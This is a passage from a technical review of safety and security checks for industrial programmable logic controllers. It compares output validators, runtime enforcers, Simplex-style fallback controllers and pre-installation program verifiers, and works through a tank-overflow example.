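The resulting validator, C2, sits between the PLC and the plant. According to Al Farooq and colleagues, C2 checks the current state of the system whenever the PLC issues a command, then decides whether to pass the command on. Its rules can therefore depend on machine state, which McLaughlin considered necessary because the safe use of a device depends on its mechanical limits and the behaviour of nearby devices. C2 also takes measures to prevent unsafe behaviour when it refuses a legitimate but slightly wrong command.

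McLaughlin evaluated C2 on six representative control systems. Checking the rules added less than 3.5% overhead, and C2 introduced no new unsafe behaviour. If the overhead is a share of the scan time, it adds less than 0.35 ms to a 10 ms scan. In 0.35 ms, the level in the tank rises by a few thousandths of a millimetre, while a robot arm moving at two metres a second travels 0.7 mm. The delay would hardly matter for most process plants.

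The result is weaker evidence of whether C2 would suit a working plant. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2020) point out in *A process calculus approach to correctness enforcement of PLCs (full version)* that the evaluation relied on simulation. Simulation is a reasonable way to measure overhead, but it cannot show how often operators would run into an overly strict rule or how long the rules would take to write. In *Securing Control Systems from the Inside*, McLaughlin (2013) called this kind of control promising but acknowledged many obstacles to practical use.

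Another concern was the size of the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the check to be reliable. An external validator with a large set of rules adds to it. *Blocking unsafe behaviors in control systems through static and dynamic policy enforcement* (2015) reviews two approaches that placed no trust in the PLC and finds them promising for existing controllers. For future controllers, it recommends building a small trusted component into the PLC as a simpler and more effective way to enforce rules.

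### Simulating a command before releasing it

Many processes have no convenient formula like the tank's, so a validator has to simulate the process to predict a command's effect.

Lerner (2015), in *Trustworthy Embedded Computing for Cyber-Physical Control*, designed a guard of this kind and applied it to a motor controller and a robot, among other systems. The guard is hardware beside the controller's processor, and the processor cannot access it. Lerner compares it to the mechanical interlocks of older machines. It monitors all the controller's communications and overrides actions that conflict with the specified limits. A full version also uses a model of the process to predict violations and act before they happen, which is meant to counter malware that behaves normally until it attacks. Lerner states that the design depends on accurate limits and that prediction also needs an accurate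 model. Engineers can adjust certain limits remotely within set bounds, but they need physical access to change anything else.

Controllers in the devices usually handle each device's safety, and control centres oversee the operation as a whole. Because both can fail and the links between them are open to attack, *Monitoring Security of Networked Control Systems* proposes monitoring commands on the network, taking the plant's physics into account.

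A guard beside the controller can work with a small model and take readings straight from the sensors. A monitor on the network can use a model of the whole plant, so it might predict that closing one valve will overload a pump two pipes away. But it has to rely on values that other computers report, and it needs much more computing power.

A validator that uses simulation has to simulate at least as far ahead as the time the plant needs to reach safety. If the tank's validator simulates only five seconds ahead, it will approve a fully open valve when the level is 2.94 m, because the predicted level is 2.99 m. By then it is too late to keep the level within its limit, since the valve needs 30 seconds to close.

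The check must also include an assumption about later commands. If it treats the current command as lasting a minute, the validator will reject a fully open valve at 2.5 m, because 60 seconds of full inflow would raise the level to 3.1 m. This is needlessly strict, because the validator can intervene again at the next scan. The rule based on p avoids the problem by treating the command as lasting one scan, after which the valve closes.

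Speed limits what the validator can simulate. To simulate 30 seconds of the process within a 10 ms scan, the model has to run 3,000 times faster than the plant. A model of a tank can easily do this, but a detailed model of a distillation column may be too slow. Engineers can often do the slow calculation in advance so that the validator only has to make a comparison, as in the formula for p.

Errors in the model matter most when they make a command look safer than it is. If the real inflow is 10% greater than the value in the model, the tank level rises by 16.5 cm while the valve closes, and the validator will approve commands that leave the level 1.5 cm above the limit. Designers can protect against this by using the worst plausible value for every quantity, but the validator will then reject more harmless commands.

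A detailed simulation is also hard to test thoroughly. Security engineers call a component that allows or blocks every attempt to use a resource a "reference monitor". CSF Tools' *AC-25*, which reproduces a NIST control, requires such a monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked and small enough to analyze and test completely. A model with hundreds of equations probably fails the last condition, which a comparison with a fixed limit easily meets. It seems better to use simple limits wherever they suffice and reserve simulation for hazards with delayed effects, such as overflow or overheating.

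### Where do the rules come from?

The easiest way to obtain rules is to record what the plant normally does. The first claim of *Operating a programmable logic controller* covers a system that records all the sensor readings and actuator commands of the original program and correlates them to produce the list of allowed outputs. A later claim covers a PLC with both checking layers but does not specify how to obtain the list. *Through the Eye of the PLC* applies a similar idea to network traffic. Its detector extracts every update to a process variable and builds a separate model of normal behaviour for each variable, without needing a specification of the plant. Koucham, Mocanu and colleagues look for attacks on processes that follow a fixed sequence of steps, and they draw on specification mining, which infers rules from records of past runs.

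Recording takes little expert work, but it misses any event that does not occur during the recording period. Suppose a relief valve opens at random, on average once in two years. The chance that a year's recording contains no opening is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. A validator that relied on such a recording would block the command to open the valve when the plant needed it.

A recording can also make existing faults look normal. If operators have been overfilling the tank by 10 cm for years, the learned limit will be 10 cm too high. A recording made while Stuxnet was altering the rotor speed could have put 1,410 Hz on the list of allowed commands.

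These weaknesses are less serious in a system that only raises alarms, such as the detector in *Through the Eye of the PLC*. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of an operator's time, whereas a validator that wrongly blocks a command may cause an accident. Learned rules that are reliable enough for raising alarms can therefore be too unreliable for an output check.

A plant can also derive the rules from a control program it trusts. Lanotte and colleagues start from a clean copy of the program and generate a monitor that allows only the actions the program could have taken at that point. In their model, malware can forge or drop actuator commands and messages between controllers. They prove that a network of infected PLCs with these monitors produces the same observable sequences of actions as a network of clean PLCs without them. So the monitor never blocks an action the clean program would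 have taken, including an emergency action that has not yet occurred. Malware can still bring a monitored PLC to a standstill, unless the monitor can also issue its own commands.

The proof concerns a mathematical model of PLCs and does not cover falsified sensor signals. The monitor also enforces the original program's behaviour even when that behaviour is wrong. If the original programmer set the tank's valve to close at 3.0 m, the monitor will still let the tank overflow. Every legitimate change to the program also requires a new monitor. The method is a poor fit for learned controllers because plants install them to act differently from the old program, and the monitor would block any action that differs.

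Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works backwards to the commands that could cause it. For the tank, an engineer starts with the overflow, finds the maximum inflow, the valve's closing time and the level sensor's error, and arrives at the 2.81 m calculated above. The result covers events that have never happened and does not depend on whether the existing program is correct.

The drawback is the amount of expert work. If a plant has 500 actuators and each takes an engineer two hours, the total is 1,000 hours. That excludes how the actuators affect each other, and 500 actuators form 124,750 pairs. Nobody will examine every pair, so the engineers have to concentrate on the equipment they judge capable of serious harm, and they may still overlook a hazard.

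Rules derived from hazard analysis are worth the expense for commands that the validator may block. Before the rules take effect, engineers can test them on a year of recorded commands and examine each command the validator would have refused. These refusals will reveal both overly strict rules and poor operating practices in the plant.

Individually sensible rules can also contradict each other. If the tank's inlet valve had the three-second limit from the patent, one rule would require the valve to open three seconds after it shut because the tank was full, while another would require it to stay shut. Engineers have to find such conflicts before the validator goes into service, by confirming that in every safe state at least one command satisfies all the rules and leads to another safe state.

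## What should happen when a command is refused?

Suppose the tank's inlet valve is fully open, the outlet is shut and the level has reached 2.81 m, where the valve has to start closing. An intruder controls the PLC, which sends "open" again, and the validator correctly refuses the command. A motor-driven valve that receives no command stays where it is, so liquid keeps entering. The level passes 3.0 m 19 seconds later, as it would have if the validator had accepted the command.

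An intruder can also cause harm by blocking commands. Malware that drops every "close" command overfills the tank just as a wrong "open" would, but the validator has no command to refuse. Lanotte and colleagues point out this gap in C2, McLaughlin's validator, which can suppress commands but cannot send one itself when the PLC fails to act in time. The designer of an output check must therefore also decide what the actuator receives when a command is wrong or missing.

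### Four responses

The mildest response is to hold the last value that the validator accepted. This suits a garbled message or a single bad scan, because the next good command arrives a few milliseconds later. But the hold needs a time limit. If the tank is at 2.5 m and the valve is fully open, the hold can last at most 31 seconds before the level reaches 2.81 m. An intruder can also exploit the hold by sending a valid "open" command while the tank is low and then only invalid commands, so that the validator itself keeps the valve open.

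The validator can instead substitute a safe command. For the tank's inlet, the safe command is "close". For a motor drive, it might be the nearest permitted value, in which case Stuxnet's 1,410 Hz would have become 1,210 Hz. Substitution works well when one actuator and one rule are enough to prevent the harm. It is riskier in a process with many connected loops, where forcing one valve shut can raise the pressure elsewhere.

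A fallback controller takes over the whole process and keeps it running, usually less efficiently. Somebody has to design, test and maintain this second controller, and it has to be ready at any moment. The remaining response is a trip, which stops production but is easier to verify because the end state is known in advance.

### Processes for which "off" is not safe

A trip only helps if the plant has a safe state to stop in. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a hospital pump that delivers a painkiller whenever the patient presses a button. Too much of the drug can be lethal, and nobody can verify the patient's judgement, but the pump can refuse to deliver another dose, which leaves the patient in pain but alive. An aircraft in flight, Sha's other main example, cannot safely stop.

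In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) experimented on a small machine of the same sort, an inverted pendulum. A motor moves a cart along a track to balance a rod upright on top of it. If the motor stops, the rod falls, so the only safe behaviour is to keep controlling it.

In many industrial processes, some equipment must stop and other equipment must keep running for the plant to stay safe. In a reactor whose contents give off heat, the safe state usually means stopping the feed while the cooling water and the stirrer keep running. The right command can also change with the state of the plant. In the water plant that Lanotte and colleagues simulated, one pump must run when its tank is nearly full, to prevent an overflow, and stop when the tank is nearly empty, because running dry would damage it. A validator with one fixed "safe" command for that pump would be wrong in one of those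 two states.

Engineers partly decide a valve's safe position when they buy it, since a spring can drive it open or shut if the power or air supply fails. The validator's safe command should normally move the valve to the same position as the spring would. Otherwise, a power cut will move the valve out of the position the validator commanded.

### The cost of a false trip

A validator on a PLC with a 10 ms scan checks 8.64 million sets of commands a day. If it wrongly refuses one in a million, it makes between eight and nine false refusals a day. If each one tripped a plant that takes four hours to restart, a day's refusals would require about 35 hours of restarts, so the plant would hardly ever run. If the validator instead substitutes "close" for that one scan, a valve with a 30-second stroke moves by 0.03% of its travel, and the next scan corrects it.

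It therefore makes sense to respond at once with a minor, reversible action, and to trip only if the refusals persist. Waiting for 100 refusals in a row takes one second, in which the tank's level can rise by at most a centimetre. Random errors will almost never cause that many refusals in a row, but a badly calibrated sensor or a mistaken rule easily can, so waiting does not help against those.

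A needless trip loses production and also creates some danger, because the restart takes the equipment through temperatures, pressures and valve positions that it seldom reaches in normal running. Operators who have been through several false trips also have a strong motive to switch the validator off. And if the validator trips the plant at every forbidden command, an intruder who can make the PLC send such a command can shut down the plant at will.

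### Correcting the commands one by one

Runtime enforcement is the most fully developed form of substitution. A monitor sits between a program and the outside world and changes the program's actions as they occur, so that a stated property always holds. According to Lanotte and colleagues, the earliest such monitors could only terminate a program that broke a rule. Termination may be acceptable for a web browser, but on a PLC it leaves the valve in whatever position it was in.

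Their own monitors are edit automata, which can allow an action, suppress it, or insert another action before it. Each monitor has a finite number of states, and its current state determines how it treats the next action.

Suppose a PLC must send "close" in any scan in which the level reads high, but malware controls the PLC. When the PLC reads "high", the monitor switches to accepting only "close". The PLC sends "open", and the monitor suppresses it. When the PLC then tries to end its scan, the monitor inserts "close" and lets the scan end. If the PLC had sent "close" itself, the monitor would have passed it on and inserted nothing.

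An algorithm builds the automaton from the rule. If the hazard and the equipment remain the same, a monitor built from a rule about the valve can stay in place while engineers rewrite the control program, unlike the monitors that Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2020) derived from the program itself.

When a rule permits several commands and the PLC has sent none of them, the implementation selects one using a fixed order of priority supplied by the designer. The designer chooses the safe state by setting this order, and that choice cannot be checked with a theorem.

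### Soundness, transparency and deadlock

Let e be a rule and let [e] be the set of all sequences of actions that obey it. Lanotte and colleagues prove two main properties of their monitors:

- Soundness: every sequence that leaves the monitored PLC is the beginning of some sequence in [e].
- Transparency: if the PLC's own sequence is already in [e], the monitor passes every action unchanged.

Together, soundness and transparency mean that the monitor intervenes whenever the rule requires it and at no other time. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A monitor that sends "close" in every scan is sound for the overflow rule, although the tank never fills, and one that allows everything is transparent. The proof of transparency requires a deterministic rule, in which the alternatives at each point begin with different actions, so that the PLC's next action shows which alternative it is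 following.

A transparent monitor does not interfere with compliant behaviour, so if it corrects a healthy PLC, the rule or the measurements must be wrong.

A sound monitor could still bring the plant to a standstill if it suppressed everything a corrupted PLC sent and then waited for a correct action, which might never come. A monitor that can also insert actions avoids this. It suppresses the wrong commands until the PLC reaches the end of its scan, then keeps the PLC on standby while it completes the scan with a safe sequence of its own.

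The theorem that rules out such a deadlock holds only if the rule allows for the fixed number of time steps, k, that the PLC waits at the start of each scan for its sensor signals to settle. Otherwise the rule may require an action while the PLC is still waiting, and neither the PLC nor the monitor can proceed, because the monitor can add or remove commands but cannot skip time. The monitor also needs time to finish a scan on the PLC's behalf, so the mathematical model assumes that the PLC uses less than half of its maximum cycle time. Lanotte and colleagues consider this assumption unnecessary if the monitor runs on a fast chip.

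The proofs also rely on the hardware assumptions described earlier (an isolated enforcer that nobody reconfigures while it runs, and sensors that send genuine readings) and on secure channels between the enforcer and the PLC. The proofs still hold if malware falsifies readings inside the PLC, because the enforcer receives the genuine values first, and if malware in several PLCs cooperates.

The proof does not cover a PLC that stops altogether. The monitor inserts its commands when the PLC tries to end a scan, and the attacker model excludes malware that overruns the cycle limit. Crashes and power failures can still stop a PLC, so a monitor in a real plant also needs a timeout that sends the safe command when scans stop arriving.

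### Five attacks on a simulated water plant

Lanotte and colleagues tested the method on a simplified version of SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant that researchers use for security experiments. Two pumps fill tank 1. A valve lets water from tank 1 flow through a filter into tank 2, and a third pump returns water from tank 3 to the filter. A laptop simulated the tanks, pumps and valve. Three Raspberry Pi boards, which are small, cheap computers, ran the control programs as PLCs, one for each tank. Each PLC had an enforcer on its own programmable chip.

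PLC 2 measures the level in tank 2, but PLC 1 operates the valve that fills it. So when tank 2 is full, PLC 2 has to send PLC 1 a request to close the valve.

The team first gave each PLC one rule to prevent overflow. When the level in tank 1 was high, PLC 1 had to keep its two pumps off for a set number of scans. When tank 2 was high, PLC 2 had to keep sending close requests. When tank 3 was high, PLC 3 had to run its pump. The team then loaded PLC 1 with malware that stayed inactive for 500 seconds and then dropped every command to close the valve.

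Tank 2 overflowed even though all three rules were satisfied. PLC 2 repeatedly sent requests to close the valve, as its rule required, but PLC 1 did not act on them. No enforcer intervened to close the valve, because no rule required PLC 1 to carry out PLC 2's requests. The overflow therefore did not contradict the theorems.

The team added a rule that PLC 1 must obey every close request in the same scan. In the next run, the enforcer inserted the missing "close" commands, and tank 2 stayed within its limit.

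A rule linking the level in tank 2 directly to the valve would have been simpler, but each enforcer has access only to the signals of its own PLC. This restriction keeps the enforcers small and lets engineers add more of them, but protection against one hazard may then depend on a chain of rules in several devices. Engineers therefore have to trace each hazard from the measurement through every message to the actuator and confirm that a rule covers each step.

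With the extra rule in place, the enforcers contained all five attacks:

| What the malware did | Aim | Rule that stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped PLC 1's "close" commands | Overflow tank 2 | PLC 1 obeys each close request in the same scan |
| Made PLC 2 read tank 2 as 30 units too low | Overflow tank 2 | PLC 2 requests closing while the true level is high |
| Made PLC 1 open and close the valve rapidly | Wear out the valve | The valve may not both open and close within 10,000 scans (10 seconds) |
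| Made PLC 2's reading jump between low and high, so that its requests alternated | Wear out the valve | The same 10-second rule on PLC 1 |
| Made PLC 3 run its pump with tank 3 empty | Damage the pump | The pump stays off for a set time after tank 3 reads low |

The false low reading shows why the original rule for PLC 2 was still necessary, since PLC 1 can't carry out a request that PLC 2 never sends. The rapid switching of the valve was hard to notice by other means because the level in tank 2 stayed within its normal range throughout.

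The paper tests the two valve rules separately, but they would conflict in one controller. If a close request arrives one second after the valve opens, one rule requires the valve to close in that scan, while the other keeps it open until the ten seconds are over. An engineer could remove the conflict by always allowing the valve to close and making it wait before it reopens. This still limits wear, and a delay in opening cannot overfill tank 2.

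The enforcers need little hardware. Rules covering 1,000 scans used 5% of the chip's resources, and rules covering 10,000 scans used 13%. However, the number of states grows with the number of scans. A one-hour rule on a PLC with a 10 ms scan would cover 360,000 scans, so a designer would probably use a simple counter instead.

Lanotte and colleagues call the time overhead negligible. They infer this from clock rates (1 MHz for the chips, 0.1 to 1 kHz for the PLCs) and do not report a measured delay from PLC to actuator. Their network connections have a latency of about 100 microseconds, which is 1% of a 10 ms scan but 10% of a 1 ms scan. This latency does not matter for tanks and pumps at either scan time.

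The five successes do not establish a success rate, because the same team wrote the attacks and the rules, and repaired the rules after seeing an attack get through. The simulation also provides little evidence about false interventions. Lanotte and colleagues acknowledge that noisy measurements or an uncertain process could make a healthy PLC appear compromised and lead the enforcers to make harmful corrections, a problem they leave to future work.

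### Handing over to a simpler controller

Correcting single commands is of limited use for the pendulum, since no fixed command is safe for more than a moment. The Simplex architecture instead switches to a different controller. Lui Sha explained the reasoning behind it in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which Foo summarises in slides of the same title. A complex controller normally runs the plant while a simple, well-verified fallback controller stands by, and a decision module decides which controller's commands reach the plant.

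Sha explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that somebody has proved correct. The fast program may do the sorting as long as a checker confirms that the list is in order and still contains the same items. If the answer is wrong or late, the slow program takes over. A controller's command is harder to check, since often nobody can say whether it is the right one, but it may be possible to calculate whether the plant would still be recoverable afterwards. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept every other command, even without proof that it is right.

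Why should the fallback be simple, when a plant could run three good controllers and take a majority vote? Sha's argument uses a rough model in which a program's reliability is

R = e^(−C/E)

where C is its complexity and E the effort spent on it. With C = 1 and E = 10, a single program has a reliability of 90.5%. If the same effort goes into three independent versions, each reaches 74%, and a majority of them is right only 83% of the time. Now suppose half the effort goes into the complex program and half into a fallback with a tenth of its complexity. Their reliabilities are 82% and 98%, and the chance that at least one works is 99.6%. This assumes that their faults are independent and that the decision module always chooses correctly. According to Foo, Sha admits that such assumptions are hard to meet in practice.

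The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, while the secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions where the older laws can keep it stable.

### When must the fallback take over?

The set of states from which the fallback can still bring the plant back without crossing a limit is the recovery region. Sha computes it with a Lyapunov function, a measure of the distance from the setpoint that never grows while the fallback is in control. Let x be the list of deviations from the setpoint and P a matrix of fixed weights. The usual choice is the quadratic function

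V(x) = xᵀPx

and the complex controller may run only while V(x) ≤ 1. The states that satisfy this condition form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid if there are more than two variables. The designer looks for the largest one that fits inside all the plant's limits.

The tank gives a small example. Suppose the outlet draws a steady 0.01 cubic metres a second, so that the level stays constant with the inlet half open. Let x₁ = h − 2.5 be the deviation of the level in metres, and x₂ = v − 0.5 that of the valve opening. The level changes at the rate 0.01x₂. Let the fallback controller move the valve at the rate −0.01x₁ − 0.02x₂, which takes at most about a third of the valve's top speed inside the region found below. With 4 as the weight for each variable,

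V = 4x₁² + 4x₂²

dV/dt = 8x₁(0.01x₂) + 8x₂(−0.01x₁ − 0.02x₂) = −0.16x₂²

This is never positive, so once V is at most 1, the fallback keeps it there. V ≤ 1 also implies that x₁ is at most 0.5, so the level is at most 3.0 m. With the valve half open, the complex controller may let the level rise to 3.0 m. With the valve 80% open, it must hand over to the fallback by 2.9 m, and at 90% by 2.8 m.

Switching only when the plant reaches its limit would be useless, and Foo compares it to braking a car just before it hits a wall. Even V = 1 is slightly too late, because the decision module needs time to act and its measurements contain errors. A hostile controller that opens the valve at full speed can raise V by about 0.03 during a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, and a level sensor that reads 2 cm low can make the measured V 0.08 too low. The handover should therefore come at about V = 0.89, or earlier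 if the valve responds with a delay.

An ellipse is a convenient shape, but it can exclude harmless states. An empty tank filling at full flow is excluded, with V = 26, even though it is minutes from overflowing, so start-up needs its own region or procedure. Other functions can describe less regular regions. For example, Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates, which are proofs that no path under the fallback leads from the region to an unsafe state.

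Recovery can also be slow. If the level starts at 3.0 m with the valve half open, the tank's fallback takes about six and a half minutes to bring it within 5 cm of the setpoint. That is harmless in a tank but may be too slow for a hot vessel. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticise existing fallback designs for setting no deadline for the correction.

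### S3A, a security version

Simplex began as protection against software faults. In 2013, Mohan and colleagues published S3A, the Secure System Simplex Architecture, which adapted Simplex to protect against malware. They put the fallback controller and the decision module for their pendulum on a separate programmable chip and ran the complex controller on an ordinary computer. The sensors and the motor were connected to the chip, so the computer could reach the motor only through the chip.

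The decision module also switched if the control program's run time was abnormal. Control programs are repetitive, and this one took between 4.8 and 5.4 microseconds per run. The chip timed every run and handed control to the fallback if one took less than 4.6 or more than 5.7 microseconds. To imitate malware, the team added arithmetic to the control program, and even the smallest addition pushed the run time outside the permitted range.

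The chip could detect such a change within 5.7 microseconds. The team also tested a decision module that monitored only the physical state. When they took over the controller and drove the motor at full voltage in the direction that would topple the rod fastest, this module took five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, to detect the attack. (A table in the paper gives 10 milliseconds, which does not fit the controller's rate of 50 cycles a second.) The timing check therefore gives an early warning, and the check on the pendulum's state remains in place if an attacker imitates the normal timing.

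The warning causes some false handovers. Other traffic on the computer's internal connections occasionally delayed a run well beyond the normal range, even though the team had disabled interrupts and switched off a processor core to keep the timing steady. Mohan and colleagues expect steadier timing on dedicated control hardware. They add that PLCs would probably need different measurements, and that a decision module does not protect against hazards it does not monitor.

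### Correction compared with handover

Handover needs a better plant model because the designer has to predict how the whole process will move under the fallback controller from every state in the recovery region. An error in that prediction can put the region's boundary in the wrong place. If wear doubles the closing time of a valve, a region calculated before the wear may include states from which the fallback can no longer recover. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change the plant's behaviour so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. Foo notes that chemical processes typically have no precise model, so engineers may have to find the recovery region by experiment.

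A correcting monitor requires less knowledge of the process than handover does, but it still requires some. To limit how long a valve may stay open, the designer has to know roughly how long the tank takes to overflow, and can then choose a much shorter time. Correction therefore seems the better choice for a tank, a pump or a motor with a clear safe command. Handover is worth the extra effort where the process needs continuous control to remain safe.

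A filter can also blend the commands of the normal and backup controllers instead of switching between them. The filter in *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems* (2025) gives the backup more weight as the state approaches the edge of an ellipsoid, which avoids an abrupt change. However, it has so far kept only a simulated quadrotor drone stable, and it still depends on a model of the process.

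Handover to a fallback fails more visibly than correction, because the plant runs differently and operators can tell that something has happened, even if the fallback turns out to be inadequate. A monitor that corrects commands can keep a compromised PLC looking healthy for months, because the tank never overflows and nobody has a reason to investigate. Every correction should therefore raise an alarm. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu proposed in 2020 that the monitor alert the plant's engineers so that they can reinstall the PLC's program. A missing rule is even harder to notice than a corrected command, because the enforcers have no violation to report, as in the first test on the water plant.

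## How is a change to the controller's program checked before it is installed?

The enforcers in the simulated water plant corrected PLCs that were already running malware. An update check is meant to stop a harmful program before it runs, whether an intruder wrote it or an engineer made a mistake. A sender check verifies who sent the program, and a file check verifies that the file is the one somebody approved. A behaviour check examines what the program will do to the plant, since a program that passes the other two checks can still overfill a tank.

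### Passwords, hashes and signatures

Controllers commonly use passwords to check who is sending a program change. In *A Trusted Safety Verifier for Process Controller Code* (2014), McLaughlin, Zonouz and colleagues studied controllers from four manufacturers with a combined 74% of the market. All four relied on passwords alone, typically with one level of privilege, and owners could switch the password off. Some Siemens systems checked the password in the engineering software instead of the controller, so an attacker could get in by writing software that skipped the check.

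A file check usually compares hashes, which are short values computed from the whole file. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the hash. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), the list that Fluchs introduced, recommends hashes or simpler checksums for PLC code. A digital signature also lets the recipient check who sent the file, because only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature and anyone with the matching public key can verify it.

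*Method for Verifying an Application Program in a Failsafe Programmable Logic Controller* (Kydles and Walter, 2012), a Siemens patent application, describes a file check for PLCs that perform safety functions. The check is meant to catch loading errors, such as pieces of an old program left in memory. The engineering computer calculates a check value from the finished program, keeps one copy and sends another to the PLC. Before the program starts, the PLC recalculates the value from the contents of its main memory and compares the result with its copy. It also sends its copy back to the engineering computer, which compares it with the one it kept. If either comparison fails, the PLC goes to a safe state. The second comparison catches a download that never arrived, which the first would miss because the old program still matches its old check value.

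The check value may be a simple checksum, which detects accidental damage well. But an attacker can construct a different program with the same checksum, so protection against attack needs a cryptographic hash. Even a perfect hash doesn't help if malware on the engineering computer alters the program before the computer calculates the hash. Every later comparison then succeeds, because the hash matches the altered program. A signature has the same weakness if the signing key is on that computer or if somebody has stolen it, as happened with Stuxnet.

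A plant can keep the signing key on a separate computer, where a second engineer reads each program before signing it. This improves security because an intruder then has to compromise both machines or deceive the reviewer. But it is a manual check of the program's behaviour, and it works only if the reviewer notices what the program will do. The reviewer also normally reads the source code, while the PLC runs a compiled version. Dong, Raj and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovering Blind-Trust Vulnerabilities in PLC Binaries via State Machine Recovery* that the compiling tools can introduce faults that the source does not show.

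### A list of allowed changes

The patent *Operating a programmable logic controller* describes one layer that compares output commands with a list and a second that compares program updates with a list. The second layer is inside the PLC and checks every change, whoever sent it, including a complete program for an empty controller. Its list can name the functions a program may use and set a range for each parameter. The layer can compile the list of functions from earlier programs in the same PLC or neighbouring ones, and forbid all other functions.

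The patent also describes three ways to restrict who may change the list. The manufacturer can fix it permanently, the PLC can accept changes only from someone with physical access, or the plant can let only a "super-user" change it, someone other than the engineer who updates the programs. An intruder with one engineer's account then cannot both widen the list and load a program that exploits the change. But separating the roles gives little protection if the super-user and the engineer log in from the same infected computer.

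The inventors state that, under their three-second rule, the PLC would reject the attacker's program that shuts the valve for ten seconds. A list of functions and ranges would not be enough to reject it. The attacker needs only a comparison, a timer and an assignment to the valve, which most control programs contain, and ten seconds may be a normal setting for another timer. The layer would have to work out from the code that some sequence of inputs keeps the valve shut for too long, and the patent names no procedure for doing so. The patent does allow for properties that the PLC can check only during operation, so the output check would have to enforce the three-second rule.

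### The Trusted Safety Verifier

McLaughlin and colleagues built the Trusted Safety Verifier (TSV), a device that analyses the program's code. It is a Raspberry Pi computer placed between the plant's network and the PLC. It intercepts every program sent to the PLC and forwards only those that satisfy the plant's safety properties. The analysis is the same whether an engineer, an intruder or a language model wrote the program.

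Engineers write the properties in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. For a set of traffic lights, let g₁ and g₂ be true when the lights for two crossing streets are green. The property

G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂)

states that at all times (G, for "globally") the two are not both green.

TSV first translates the program from instruction list, a low-level PLC language to which programs in the graphical languages can be reduced. Instructions in this language have side effects. For instance, an "and" instruction also changes status bits that later instructions may read. TSV replaces each instruction with several simpler ones that make every effect explicit.

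It then executes one scan of the program with symbols in place of numbers. McLaughlin and colleagues illustrate this with a program that halves its input if the input is above 10, then adds 6 and outputs the result. The property to be checked is that the output never exceeds 12. Testing every value of a 32-bit input would take 2³² (about 4.3 billion) cases. With symbols there are only two: the output is input/2 + 6 for inputs above 10, and input + 6 for the rest.

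TSV uses these formulas to build a graph in which each step is one scan. Each state records the program's variables as formulas and whether each statement in the property is true. In the example, the two cases split into four input ranges. Inputs up to 6 are safe, those above 6 and up to 10 break the rule, those above 10 and up to 12 are safe, and those above 12 break it. An engineer who tested only 5 and 11 would miss both unsafe ranges.

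Because PLC programs keep values from one scan to the next, TSV extends the graph scan by scan, starting with all variables at zero. It merges states whose formulas are equal, which reduced 24 states to 12 in part of the traffic-light graph. A model checker then searches the graph for a path that violates the property. If it finds one, TSV blocks the program and reports a counterexample, a concrete sequence of events that leads to the violation.

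To demonstrate this, the team added a few lines to the traffic-light program to turn the lights green in both directions after one normal cycle. TSV blocked the program and reported the timer values at which the violation occurred. It could then identify the line responsible by running the program again with those values.

TSV checks only the values at the end of each scan. *Reasoning about Programmable Logic Controllers* (Garanina, Anureev and colleagues, 2020) shows why this matters, using the rule that cooling must always be on above a critical temperature. If the program updates the cooler last, the rule can fail in the middle of a scan but hold at the end. The machinery receives only the final values, so rejecting such a program would be a false alarm.

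### Six programs and a limit on depth

McLaughlin and colleagues tried TSV on six programs, each with one or two safety properties:

| Program | A property it had to satisfy |
|---|---|
| Controller for a continuous quantity | The controlled quantity never exceeds a fixed value |
| Traffic lights | Crossing streets are never green together |
| Assembly line | The belt does not move while an arm is down |
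| Stacker | The machine never pushes the product out while the melter is working |
| Parcel sorter | No more than one arm extends at a time |
| Railway interlocking | Two trains never have conflicting routes |

A check limited to ten scans took less than three minutes on average, but the time rises steeply with depth. For the traffic lights, building the graph to a depth of ten took about a minute on the Raspberry Pi, while a depth of 14 took 17 minutes (two minutes on a desktop computer). Even 17 minutes seems acceptable for a planned change, because the old program keeps running the plant in the meantime. The programs are small, and the one attack the paper reports in detail is the team's own, so the results are better evidence of speed than of how many real attacks TSV would catch.

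The depth limit is a more serious weakness. McLaughlin and colleagues point out that an attacker's program could count to 15 before doing any harm. They suggest raising the limit where the plant needs it, or rejecting any program that can produce more than 14 different outputs in a row. Rejecting such programs might also block a legitimate one that opens a valve in 20 small steps.

The plant has to trust TSV's own code, about 17,850 lines, as well as Linux, a model checker and a program that solves logical formulas. That is far less to trust than a whole control system but far more than a comparison with a fixed limit. Someone must be physically present to change the safety properties. TSV reports violations through a separate alarm, in case the operators' computers are compromised, and a switch in the plant can bypass TSV in an emergency.

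The device does not protect against forged sensor readings, an insider on the plant floor, or compromised firmware, which could bypass the verified program. *Distributed Just Ahead Of Time Verification of Cyber Physical Critical Infrastructures* discusses adding secure boot, which restricts a PLC to known firmware, and a second device that checks the signals between the PLC and the plant.

### A one-line change that passes its test

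Suppose the tank has a switch that turns on when the level reaches 2.81 m. The following program, written in a language called structured text, keeps the inlet valve shut while the switch is on and for about ten seconds afterwards. The PLC scans every 100 ms, so ten seconds is 100 scans. The last line saves the reading for an alarm log.

```
IF level_high THEN wait := 100; END_IF;
IF wait > 0 THEN
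    inlet := FALSE;
    wait := wait - 1;
ELSE
    inlet := fill_request;
END_IF;
was_high := level_high;
```

An engineer wants production to resume sooner and decides that the ten seconds should start when the switch first turns on. Only the first line changes:

```
IF level_high AND NOT was_high THEN wait := 100; END_IF;
```

In a test run, the engineer turns the level signal on for five seconds. The inlet shuts at once and reopens five seconds after the signal goes off, as intended.

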